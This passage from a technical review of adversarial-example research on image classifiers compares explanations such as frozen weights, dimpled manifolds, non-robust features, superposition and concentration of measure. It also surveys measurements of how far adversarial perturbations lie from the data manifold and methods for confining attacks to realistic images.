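A large gradient does not guarantee that a small change will flip the label, because the gradient can change along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that such a change exists. They add up the frozen parts of all the weight vectors, with a plus sign for neurons that push towards the other label and a minus sign for neurons that support the current one. Moving along this sum raises the input to every neuron of the first kind and lowers the input to every neuron of the second. Its length is at most

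$$\|z\| \;\leq\; 8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)| \cdot \frac{m}{k'} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that push towards the other label. The direction does not depend on $x_0$, apart from a reversal of sign between the two classes, so a single pattern can flip any input in the subspace if the attacker scales it correctly.

The proof requires $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which keeps the neurons' frozen parts from interfering with one another. This is very restrictive, allowing at most three hidden neurons for inputs the size of an MNIST scan and about 200 for full-size ImageNet photographs. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof technique. The constants are also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the right way, the guaranteed length is at least 45 times the output, which for an output of 3 is far longer than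 an MNIST scan. The result is mainly about scaling. As $d$ grows, the length of a typical input grows as $\sqrt{d}$, while the outputs of the least confidently classified training points grow only about as fast as a power of $\log d$.

### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If the frozen weights cause the large off-subspace gradient, starting with smaller weights should shrink it. Melamed and colleagues show that when the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$, this gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Lowering $\beta$ from the usual $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ brings the bound below $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for MNIST-sized inputs.

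$L_2$ regularisation, which adds a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the squared size of the weights to the loss, has a similar effect. Every step multiplies the frozen parts by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and no data gradient offsets this shrinkage. After $T$ steps, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of their original size remains. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, a tenfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps.

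The researchers tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere and MNIST scans reduced to 32 dimensions, both inside a 784-dimensional space. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor made the networks harder to attack, both off the subspace and without restrictions, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace. Nobody has yet extended the theorem to curved manifolds, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

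### Does the effect disappear with more training?

Longer training should also make the frozen weights matter less. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) relies on an earlier theorem that, under the logistic loss, the weights of a two-layer network grow without limit and their direction approaches a weighted sum of training inputs. The frozen part stays the same size, so it becomes a vanishing share of the weights, while the output at $x_0$ keeps growing, so the attacker needs ever larger changes. In practice, though, training always stops. Melamed and colleagues point out that the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as outputs grow, so training nearly halts once the outputs reach about $\log^2 d$.

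Haldar and colleagues propose a different cause that would persist even after training to convergence. In their model, the data form clusters. Each cluster has a low-dimensional signal plus its own random offset in the full input space, and all its members share a label. The offset therefore helps predict the label, and the network learns to use it. An attacker can exploit the offsets without changing the signal.

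Let $g$ be the number of input values (the ambient dimension) minus the number of dimensions in the signal (the intrinsic dimension). As $g$ grows, the $L_\infty$ size of a change off the signal's subspace that is sufficient for an attack shrinks towards zero, roughly as $\sqrt{\log g / g}$. Its $L_2$ size levels off, and an attack within the subspace can then be just as short. The theory therefore does not predict that the shortest $L_2$ attack leaves the subspace. In simulations, however, unrestricted attacks lay increasingly off the subspace as the ambient dimension rose, and neither small starting weights nor regularisation helped much.

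The researchers also widened the gap on real images by adding a grey border to MNIST scans, which increases the number of pixels without adding information. The border made a convolutional network easier to attack. Because the border pixels have the value 0.5 rather than 0, training updates the weights on them. In a fully connected layer, these pixels would act as extra bias terms that only an attacker can vary.

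In another test, Haldar and colleagues trained networks to separate dogs from churches at three resolutions. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30 while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, and the networks became more vulnerable to $L_\infty$ attacks. Part of that increase is due to the norm, because the same $L_\infty$ limit allows changes five times as long in $L_2$ when there are 25 times as many values.

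### Codimension and gradient leaking

The number of unused directions, $\ell$, is the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued that a high codimension makes adversarial examples more common. It also makes measurements of a gradient's direction easy to misread. If real CIFAR-10 images vary in about 20 of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has only 0.65% of its squared length along the manifold and meets it at about 85 degrees. A gradient would therefore look almost perpendicular to the data even if its direction were random.

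Li, Cheng and colleagues propose in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* that training favours off-manifold gradients. They observe that adding any function that is zero on the manifold to a classifier doesn't change its training loss or test accuracy, so neither can rule out steep slopes off the manifold. Their gradient leaking hypothesis is that, in typical networks, the part of the gradient along the manifold, $v_\parallel$, is much smaller than the part perpendicular to it, $v_\perp$.

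To test this, they approximated the manifold by the leading principal components of the images, the directions in which the images vary most. For a gradient $g$ and components $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, the share of the gradient in that subspace is

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g^\top v_i)^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

A random direction would have a share of $n$ divided by the number of input values, which gives a baseline for their results.

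| Network | Components | Share of image variation | Share of a random direction | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 96.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 96.9% | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 99.4% | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 400 | 90% | at most 0.3% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6,351 | 99% | at most 4.2% | 44.9% |

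In every row, the main components account for a far smaller share of the gradient than of the images. For CIFAR-10, the gradients' share in the 300 main components is below what chance would give, while for ImageNet the gradient's share is about seven to ten times the chance level. Training on ImageNet therefore seems to turn gradients towards the data, but the chance level is so low that most of the gradient still lies outside the main components.

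The way the share changes during training is evidence against frozen weights as the main cause. If they were the main cause, leaking should be worst at the start and fade as the other weights grow. In the CIFAR-10 networks, leaking was severe before training and lowest after the first epoch (one pass through the data), but then it grew again. Li and colleagues infer that networks first learn from the large-scale variation in images and later from small-scale features, such as textures, that also help predict the label.

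They also trained networks on images projected onto the first 800 components and tested them on the originals. The projection removes any small-scale features outside those components, but by the frozen-weights argument, the matching weights should stay at their random starting values. In a DenseNet, the gradient's share in the 800 components rose from 27% to 82%. The average change needed to fool the network grew from 0.090 to 0.160 in $L_2$ length, and the error rate on clean images rose from 5.9% to 7.0%. Most of the off-subspace gradient had therefore come from something the network learned. The comparison is imperfect because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so individual directions can't be frozen as cleanly as in the theorem's network.

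Leaking does not explain all of the vulnerability either. A DenseNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, needed changes of 0.664 on average, although only 64% of its gradient lay in the 800 components.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, might end up so close to the data. In its three-dimensional analogy, the real images lie on a flat horizontal sheet, with clusters of cats and guacamole scattered across it. According to the model, training bends a second sheet, the decision boundary, until it nearly coincides with the first, passing slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole, instead of forming the more obvious vertical walls between the clusters.

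The model includes two testable claims. The first is that training quickly brings the decision boundary close to the image manifold, in a "clinging" phase, and then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training example on the correct side. The second is that training produces steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, which let the network give confident answers even though the dimples are shallow. If so, an attacker only has to cross a dimple, which would explain why adversarial changes are so small and look like noise rather than the target class.

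Shamir and colleagues observed both phases when training small networks on a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. They also found that, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, but the starting distance was already small, which left little room to observe clinging. Li and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with the two phases. If the boundary has just flattened against the manifold, its gradients should point away from the manifold, yet in their networks the gradient was best aligned with the data after the first epoch. The two studies measured different quantities, distance and direction, on different networks. Measuring both at every epoch of a single training run would show whether the results conflict.

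In the dimpled manifold model, gradient descent builds the steep slopes because they make the task easier, so training plays a more active role than in the frozen-weights theorem. Both predict off-manifold attacks, but only the theorem predicts that smaller starting weights would remove most of the vulnerability.

### Predictive but fragile features

Another explanation is that adversarial changes alter features that do help predict the class but that people do not notice or use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call these non-robust features. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Using that texture would improve accuracy, so a classifier trained only for accuracy is likely to rely on it, and an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change.

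The best evidence is an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe in a two-class version. The experimenter trains a network on photographs of cats and guacamole, then uses it to alter every cat slightly until the network labels it guacamole, and every guacamole until the network labels it a cat. The experimenter then trains a new network from scratch on only the altered pictures, with those visibly wrong labels. Every cat picture in the new network's training set is labeled "guacamole", yet the network correctly classifies many ordinary test photographs of cats. The changes must therefore have contained something that also distinguishes real cats from real guacamole.

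This is hard to explain with frozen weights. Real test images have no component in directions absent from the data, so nothing a second network learned about those directions could help it classify them. Frozen weights also fail to explain transfer, the common finding that an attack on one network often fools another. The frozen parts of two networks with different random starting weights are nearly orthogonal, so a direction that fools one should barely affect the other.

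The dimpled manifold model explains the experiment differently. It places the altered cats just below the original manifold and the altered guacamole just above it. The second network's boundary settles between these altered pictures and the places where the originals would be, which puts the originals on the correct side. No training pictures lie in those places, so the explanation depends on the boundary staying at just the right distance from the altered pictures. Shamir and colleagues say their account need not contradict the one based on features, and they list transfer as the model's main open problem.

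Changing non-robust features can leave an image on the manifold, because a feature can predict the label only if real images vary at least slightly along its direction. But an attack that reverses many such features by several times their natural spread would produce a very improbable image, as in the 101-coordinate example. Haldar and colleagues' cluster offsets are a borderline case because they predict the label but lie outside the signal's subspace.

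An experiment on synthetic data in a known subspace could distinguish between the explanations. A researcher would make the altered training set, remove the part of each change that lies within the subspace, and train the second network on the result. If the network still classified clean inputs correctly, the dimpled geometry would explain the effect. If its accuracy fell to chance, the effect would depend on features that real data contain.

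### Features in superposition

Both explanations leave open why a network responds so strongly to so many small changes at once. Two recent papers trace this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and activation $a_i$, a later layer that looks for feature $j$ reads

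$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, v_j^\top v_i$$

Interference from other features is small in natural inputs because only a few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task where the correct answer is known for every possible input. A linear network had to decide which of several groups of numbers had the largest sum, after squeezing the input through a narrow layer. The best attack direction follows from the network's weights, and PGD found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is expected, because a linear network's gradients hardly depend on the input. A more informative test widened the narrow layer until each class had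 its own dimension. It found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any attack size tried, because any change that switched the network's answer also changed the correct one.

Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the features forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

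Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a full-size image classifier, they had to rely on indirect evidence from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that separate a layer's activity into features. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, even though that attack also fools ordinary networks. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a network like ResNet18, so how much it contributes to vulnerability there is unknown. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability,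 but not that it is necessary.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks will generally leave the data manifold, because natural data do not activate features in the combinations that an attack requires. They did not measure this in their main experiments. In their artificial task, the data use every input coordinate, so an attack's combination of directions is improbable even though each direction alone is not.

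Changing a layer's width is a good test of this theory because the data, including its non-robust features, can stay the same. Regularisation provides another test. It shrinks frozen weights, but it also pushes networks to use fewer dimensions, which increases interference. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened regularisation in an image classifier, the number of dimensions in use fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the pattern expected from interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation measures the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed, so the result does not contradict Melamed and colleagues' remedy. But it suggests that regularisation could reduce one weakness while adding to another.

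### Concentration of measure

The most general explanation doesn't depend on training, or even on the classifier making mistakes. Concentration of measure is the tendency, in many high-dimensional spaces, for nearly every point to lie close to any set that fills a reasonable share of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in the cube $[0,1]^n$. If the classifier assigns class $i$ less than half of the cube's volume, then a random member of that class is either misclassified already or within an $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of an input with a different label, with probability at least

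$$1 - U_i \, \frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U_i$ is the highest density of the class. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, $U_i = 1$, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of inputs in any number of dimensions. The diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-sized images has a length of about 55.

Real images are much less spread out than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the vegetable seed class at 32 × 32 pixels fits in a box of volume $e^{-2{,}500}$, so its density must be at least $e^{2{,}500}$ somewhere. The theorem then guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 28, half the diagonal. At 96 × 96 pixels the figure is about 160, and the diagonal is 166. The guarantee would be useful only if the box estimates were wrong by an enormous factor. The researchers also cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues, which shows that a robust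 classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny volume like this. Real images at least meet that condition.

Attacks do become easier at higher resolutions, but not in the way the theorem suggests. If the required $L_2$ length stayed constant, the mean squared change per pixel value would fall 39-fold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that, for the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to just over 20, depending on the dataset. The required $L_2$ length therefore grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6, while the $L_2$ length of the images grew about sixfold.

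If concentration were the main cause, a search confined to realistic images should find adversarial examples at about the same distance as an unrestricted search. In the cube theorem, the data fill the space, so there is no manifold to leave. A related result by Fawzi and colleagues treats images as smooth functions of a random latent code and shows that adversarial examples exist among the images the codes can produce. But when Shamir and colleagues confined attacks to an estimated image manifold, the attacks needed much larger changes than unrestricted ones, while attacks confined to the perpendicular directions needed only slightly larger changes.

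## How far from real data do adversarial examples lie?

Measuring how far an adversarial example lies from the data manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, and nobody knows this for photographs. Stutz and colleagues therefore created their own dataset, FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts, drawn at 28 × 28 pixels with a random shift, shear, scale and rotation. Six numbers determine the image for a given letter and font, so the possible images form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. Because the drawing program $g$ is differentiable, gradient descent can search for the six numbers that best reproduce any given picture.

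### Projecting onto a known manifold

The researchers attacked a small convolutional network with PGD, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 and stopping as soon as the label changed. For each adversarial image $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$, they then looked for the closest image that the program could draw in the same letter and font:

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = g(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_z \|g(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2$$

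Across 4,377 adversarial examples, the closest image was almost always the original test image, so their distance to the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation.

This implies that the perturbations left the surface at almost a right angle. Close to $x$ the surface is nearly flat, so $\delta$ splits into a part along the surface, $\delta_\parallel$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\delta_\perp$, with

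$$\|\delta\|^2 = \|\delta_\parallel\|^2 + \|\delta_\perp\|^2$$

The closest point on the surface to the adversarial example is $x + \delta_\parallel$. If that point is $x$ itself, $\delta_\parallel$ must be close to zero. The example's distance from the surface alone would be weaker evidence, because even if $\delta_\parallel$ were 30% as long as the whole perturbation, the example would still be 95% of the perturbation's length from the surface.

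However, only six of the 784 dimensions lie along the manifold, so random noise would also move an image away from it by about 99.6% of the noise's length. The experiment shows that attacks leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more steeply than random noise would.

Stutz and colleagues also give a reason to expect adversarial perturbations to leave the manifold at a right angle. If training has brought the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold near $x$, moving along the manifold leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along the manifold, and an attacker can raise the loss only by leaving it. The argument is weakest near the true boundary between two classes, where the loss cannot stay constant.

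For the real handwritten characters in EMNIST, the researchers had to estimate the manifold. They took the 50 images nearest to each adversarial example, subtracted the original test image from each, and used the 50 differences as directions spanning a flat local approximation. The distance from this flat subspace again nearly matched the length of the perturbation. Chance alone would give about 97% of the length, because a random perturbation in 784 dimensions has on average only 6.4% of its squared length within a 50-dimensional subspace.

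The EMNIST test also included 667 adversarial examples made by changing the latent codes of a generative model. These lay closer to the subspace than the ordinary adversarial examples did. Even this crude approximation can therefore separate changes in a character's shape from changes that resemble noise.

### Scoring attacked images with a density model

Distance from a surface does not reveal how improbable an image is. Song and colleagues measured that separately, with a PixelCNN trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Given a new image, they counted how many of the $N$ training images had a likelihood no higher than its own. If that count is $T$, the image's p-value is

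$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image less likely than all of them gets a p-value of 1/50,001. Images from the same distribution as the training set should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unaltered test images had nearly evenly spread p-values. The test is one-sided, so it cannot flag an image for being unusually likely.

The researchers applied it to random noise and to four attacks on a network with 92% accuracy. The basic iterative method is closely related to PGD. DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The table gives the network's accuracy when each value may change by up to 2, 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

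| Change to the image | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 92% | 87% | 76% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 33% | 15% | 11% |
| Basic iterative method | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 7% | 0% | 0% |

At 8 levels, all five kinds of change shifted the p-values away from a uniform distribution. The test worked best on random noise, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which make larger changes. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they shifted the p-values less, although they harmed the classifier far more than the noise did.

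The noise results are the most informative. A PixelCNN likelihood can be expressed in bits per pixel value, with more bits for less likely images. CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0 bits, and only 175 of 10,000 needed more than 4.5. With random noise added, 9,874 did. An extra 1.5 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values makes the image about $2^{4{,}600}$ times less probable. The network still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly.

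This drop in likelihood is not specific to PixelCNN. Noise drawn uniformly from the 17 integers from −8 to 8 carries $\log_2 17 \approx 4.09$ bits per pixel value, so no model can assign noisy images fewer bits than that on average, apart from a small correction for clipping at black and white. An attack adds no randomness of this sort, because the original image and the network largely determine the result. The low likelihood of attacked images is therefore a finding about attacks, since added randomness does not explain it.

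Song and colleagues also point out that accuracy on real images does not guarantee tolerance of noise. They describe a classifier that gives the same answer as their network when an image needs fewer than 4.5 bits and guesses otherwise. They calculate that it would be right on about 90.6% of ordinary test images and 11% of noisy ones. They attribute the real network's tolerance to the built-in tendencies of neural networks.

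### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

Shamir and colleagues compared directions, using autoencoders to estimate the manifold. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. To find the directions in which real images vary around a given image, they slightly changed each number in its code and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These changes span a flat approximation to the manifold near that image, with one dimension per number in the code.

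They then divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions and a manifold of $k$ dimensions, this ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$. In a second experiment, they ran PGD while projecting every gradient step either onto the flat approximation or off it, and recorded how far each attack had to move the input. The percentages compare those distances with the distances for ordinary PGD.

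| Dataset | $k$ and $n$ | Length ratio | Ratio for a random direction | On-manifold attack | Off-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7.0 | 3.68 (364%) | 1.05 (103%) |
| CIFAR-10, planes and cars | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 1.87 (623%) | 0.305 (101%) |
| ImageNet, goldfish and white sharks | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.849 (570%) | 0.152 (102%) |

A ratio of 5.5 means an angle of about 80 degrees to the manifold. The angle was steeper than for random perturbations only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial perturbations lay closer to the manifold than random ones would.

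The second experiment mostly repeats the first. If the classifier is roughly linear over such short distances, confining the attack to the manifold shortens the usable gradient by the length ratio, so the attack has to go further by the same factor. This predicts on-manifold distances of 368%, 559% and 550%, close to the measured 364%, 623% and 570%. A gradient with a random direction would give about 700%, 490% and 650%. The large distances therefore arise mainly because the manifold has few dimensions, and are not separate evidence that networks favour off-manifold directions.

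The effect was much stronger on artificial data. Each point had 3,072 coordinates and was generated from a code of 128 numbers, so the manifold was known exactly. A flat boundary divided the codes into two classes. The length ratio for a single PGD step was 32.8 when the map from codes to points was trigonometric and 18.1 when it was polynomial, compared with the 4.9 expected by chance.

With a linear map, the ratio was 1.0001, so the step stayed almost entirely within the data's subspace. The frozen-weights theorem of Melamed and colleagues, which concerns data in a linear subspace, sets only a minimum for the off-subspace gradient. Both results can hold if the gradient within the subspace was about 70 times larger than the gradient outside it, as the ratio implies.

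The on-manifold attacks also changed what the pictures showed. In one MNIST example, the attack closed a loop at the top of a 7, and the result looked like a 9 to a person, so a classifier that labels it "9" is correct. Researchers therefore have to check that the true label has stayed the same before they count an on-manifold example as an error.

### Can a classifier be fooled on the manifold?

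*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) presents a dataset that makes that check automatic. Each 60 × 60 image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A differentiable program draws the curve from a latent code, and a geometric calculation gives the correct answer for any code. A ResNet-34, a standard image network, reached 98.75% accuracy after training on 66 million of these images.

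They then ran PGD on the latent codes, recomputing the true label after each attack. They tried nine limits on the size of the change, spanning a factor of 256. Accuracy was still 94.8% at the most damaging limit. Larger changes did less harm because they often produced curves that were easier to classify. A pixel attack with an $L_2$ norm of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%.

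The few on-manifold errors also tended to be on difficult images. The researchers measured difficulty by estimating how far each latent code was from one with a different true label. About 6% of ordinary images were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the images the network got wrong without an attack. Errors from latent attacks were nearer to the true boundary than typical images were, but not as near as the errors made without an attack. Pixel attacks succeeded on almost any image, including very easy ones. PGD can miss errors, so 94.8% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under latent attack.

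In another test, Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise to the training images, so that small pixel changes no longer took an image outside the training distribution. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks. That is probably too strong, because training on noise also smooths the classifier, which could make it harder to attack regardless of why the attacks originally worked.

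In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on standard image datasets. They ran PGD in the latent space of generative models trained to produce images of a given class. The table shows the accuracy of normally trained networks and networks trained on PGD examples, under both this attack and ordinary PGD.

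| Dataset | Normal training, PGD | Normal training, latent attack | Adversarial training, PGD | Adversarial training, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues say that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on both normally and adversarially trained networks. On normally trained networks, the latent attack beat PGD only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. The evidence is much stronger for adversarially trained networks, which resisted PGD fairly well but failed under the latent attack.

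However, the two attacks were not equally constrained. A small change to a latent code can alter many pixels by a large amount, as the researchers acknowledge, so the latent attack was not bound by the pixel limit the networks were trained against. It also starts from the generative model's reconstruction of an image, and the classifier may already misclassify that reconstruction.

To compare attacks of equal size, they restricted $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 to either the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. A normally trained network's accuracy fell to 12% when attacks used the directions of most variation and 22% when they used those of least, compared with about 5% when they could use all 3,072 directions. The directions in which images vary most were therefore more useful to an attacker, which seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues.

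### What stands in for the manifold

The different subspaces explain most of the contradiction. Shamir and colleagues let the off-manifold attack use all 2,944 directions outside their 128. Xiao and colleagues gave it only the last 500, and their attacks could not use the roughly 2,000 directions in between.

Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that those middle directions matter. In their CIFAR-10 DenseNet, principal components 301 to 800 held about 23% of the gradient but only 2.5% of the variation in the images. An attack restricted to the first 500 components can still use components 301 to 500. It may therefore move much further along some directions than real images ever do while staying inside the chosen subspace, as in the 101-coordinate example.

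The size of the effect also depends on the number of dimensions assumed for the data manifold. Replacing the autoencoder's 128 dimensions with Salvatore and colleagues' estimate of 20 would raise the length ratio for a random direction from 4.9 to 12.4, and an on-manifold attack would seem much harder even though the network had not changed. Shamir and colleagues recognise that their autoencoders may use too many dimensions, which would make the measured ratios too low.

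Their autoencoders are also too inaccurate to measure an image's position. The average distance between a reconstruction and its original was 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the attacks moved images by about 0.30 and 0.15. The mean squared errors in the same paper imply smaller reconstruction distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the changes made by the attacks. The estimated surface is therefore further from a real photograph than the adversarial example is. The researchers avoid part of this problem by using only the surface's directions, but they must assume that those directions are correct at the photograph itself.

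A poor generative model can also make on-manifold errors look more common, because some of its outputs are unrealistic. Stutz and colleagues found this with CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, where most of their supposedly on-manifold examples did not look very realistic. On FONTS, where they knew the manifold, they found genuine on-manifold errors, but these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The errors became rarer as the network trained on more images and its ordinary test error fell.

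That dependence on training data is another likely reason the two 2022 studies disagree. Kindermans and Staats used 66 million images, over a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10 provides. When they trained the same network on only about 33,000, its ordinary accuracy was 89.35%, so it presumably had many more on-manifold errors. Attacking the network trained on fewer images through the latent codes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the amount of data and how much from imperfect generative models.

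### Newer measurements and larger images

Diffusion models produce more realistic images than autoencoders do, but purifying an image with one does not necessarily show how far the image is from the manifold. Purification adds noise to an image and has the model remove it. This would measure the distance if it returned the nearest realistic image, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that *DiffPure*, a well-known purification method, does not. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the $L_2$ distance between its output and the clean image was four or five times the size of the attack.

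The clean image is realistic and lies only one attack-length from the adversarial example. The purified image must lie at least three attack-lengths from the adversarial example, so treating it as the nearest point on the manifold would overstate the distance to the manifold at least threefold. The model may well have produced some other realistic image, which would be harmless for classification but makes the method useless for measuring that distance.

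Comparing groups of images doesn't require locating a manifold. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a batch of images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it compared the images' features, which are the values in the classifier's next-to-last layer. One statistic measures how widely the features in each group are spread, and another measures how they respond to small random noise.

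Ten images were enough to detect attacks with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255 almost every time. At 1/255, using batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images, the spread statistic detected 79% of batches made with the fast gradient sign method but only 26% of those made with AutoAttack, a much stronger combination of attacks. As with the PixelCNN scores, a more effective attack can be harder to detect.

The researchers also tested whether the two statistics flag unfamiliar photographs in general, using CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar images. One statistic wrongly flagged 8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and the other 10%, while both flagged every batch of PGD examples at 4/255. Attacked images therefore differ from the reference set much more than newly collected photographs do.

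Since the features are a function of the image, a difference in their distribution means that the images' distribution differs too. But it doesn't measure how improbable any single image is. A batch of only cat pictures would also differ from a mixed reference set, even if every picture in it were an ordinary photograph.

Salvatore and colleagues measured distance in the other direction, from real images to the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. They searched for "truck" starting from photographs of other things and from random noise, then compared the distances. Across many networks the two distances rose and fell together, and photographs were only slightly closer than noise. This suggests that the short distance to an adversarial "truck" depends mostly on the network and very little on how much the starting image resembles a truck.

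## How can the search be confined to realistic inputs?

A gradient search can use a model of the data as a penalty in the objective, as a correction after each step, or as a generator whose codes the search adjusts instead of the pixels. These options differ in how they handle the 101-coordinate classifier, where the attack starts at the centre of class A and has to lower the logit from 2 to 0. The most probable way to do so lowers $s$ by almost exactly 2.

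### Penalties and projections

With a penalty, the attacker minimises the change in the logit plus $\lambda$ times the cost in nats:

$$w^\top\delta + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta = -\Sigma w/\lambda$. For any $\lambda$, this points in the same direction as the density-weighted change. A $\lambda$ of about 0.5 puts the result on the boundary, while a larger value leaves it short of the boundary and a smaller one moves it further than necessary. The attacker therefore has to search for a suitable $\lambda$, as Carlini and Wagner do for $c$.

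On image datasets, a heavy penalty can pull the search past realistic images and towards those with the highest density. For the Fashion-MNIST model described earlier, the highest-density image is completely black.

A projection moves the input back towards the data after each step, without changing the objective. In the example, it resets the minor coordinates to zero. With steps of length 0.1, ordinary gradient descent reaches the boundary in 9 steps. Projected descent takes 45, because it keeps only the small part of each step that lies along $s$. However, it lowers the input's log-density by only 2 nats, instead of 3,200. Projecting only once, at the end, would not work, because the ordinary attack lowers $s$ by just 0.4. Resetting the other coordinates would then return the logit to 1.6 and the label to A.

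For images, a diffusion model can do the projecting. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a version of PGD in which a diffusion model pulls the image back towards natural images at every step. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, write the general operation as

$$P(v) = \arg\min_{\|u - x_0\| \le \epsilon} \; \Psi(u, v) + R(u)$$

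where $v$ is the attacked image, $\Psi$ measures how far the corrected image $u$ is from it, and $R$ penalises distance from the data manifold. The projection is thus a small penalised optimisation of its own, and the norm bound still applies.

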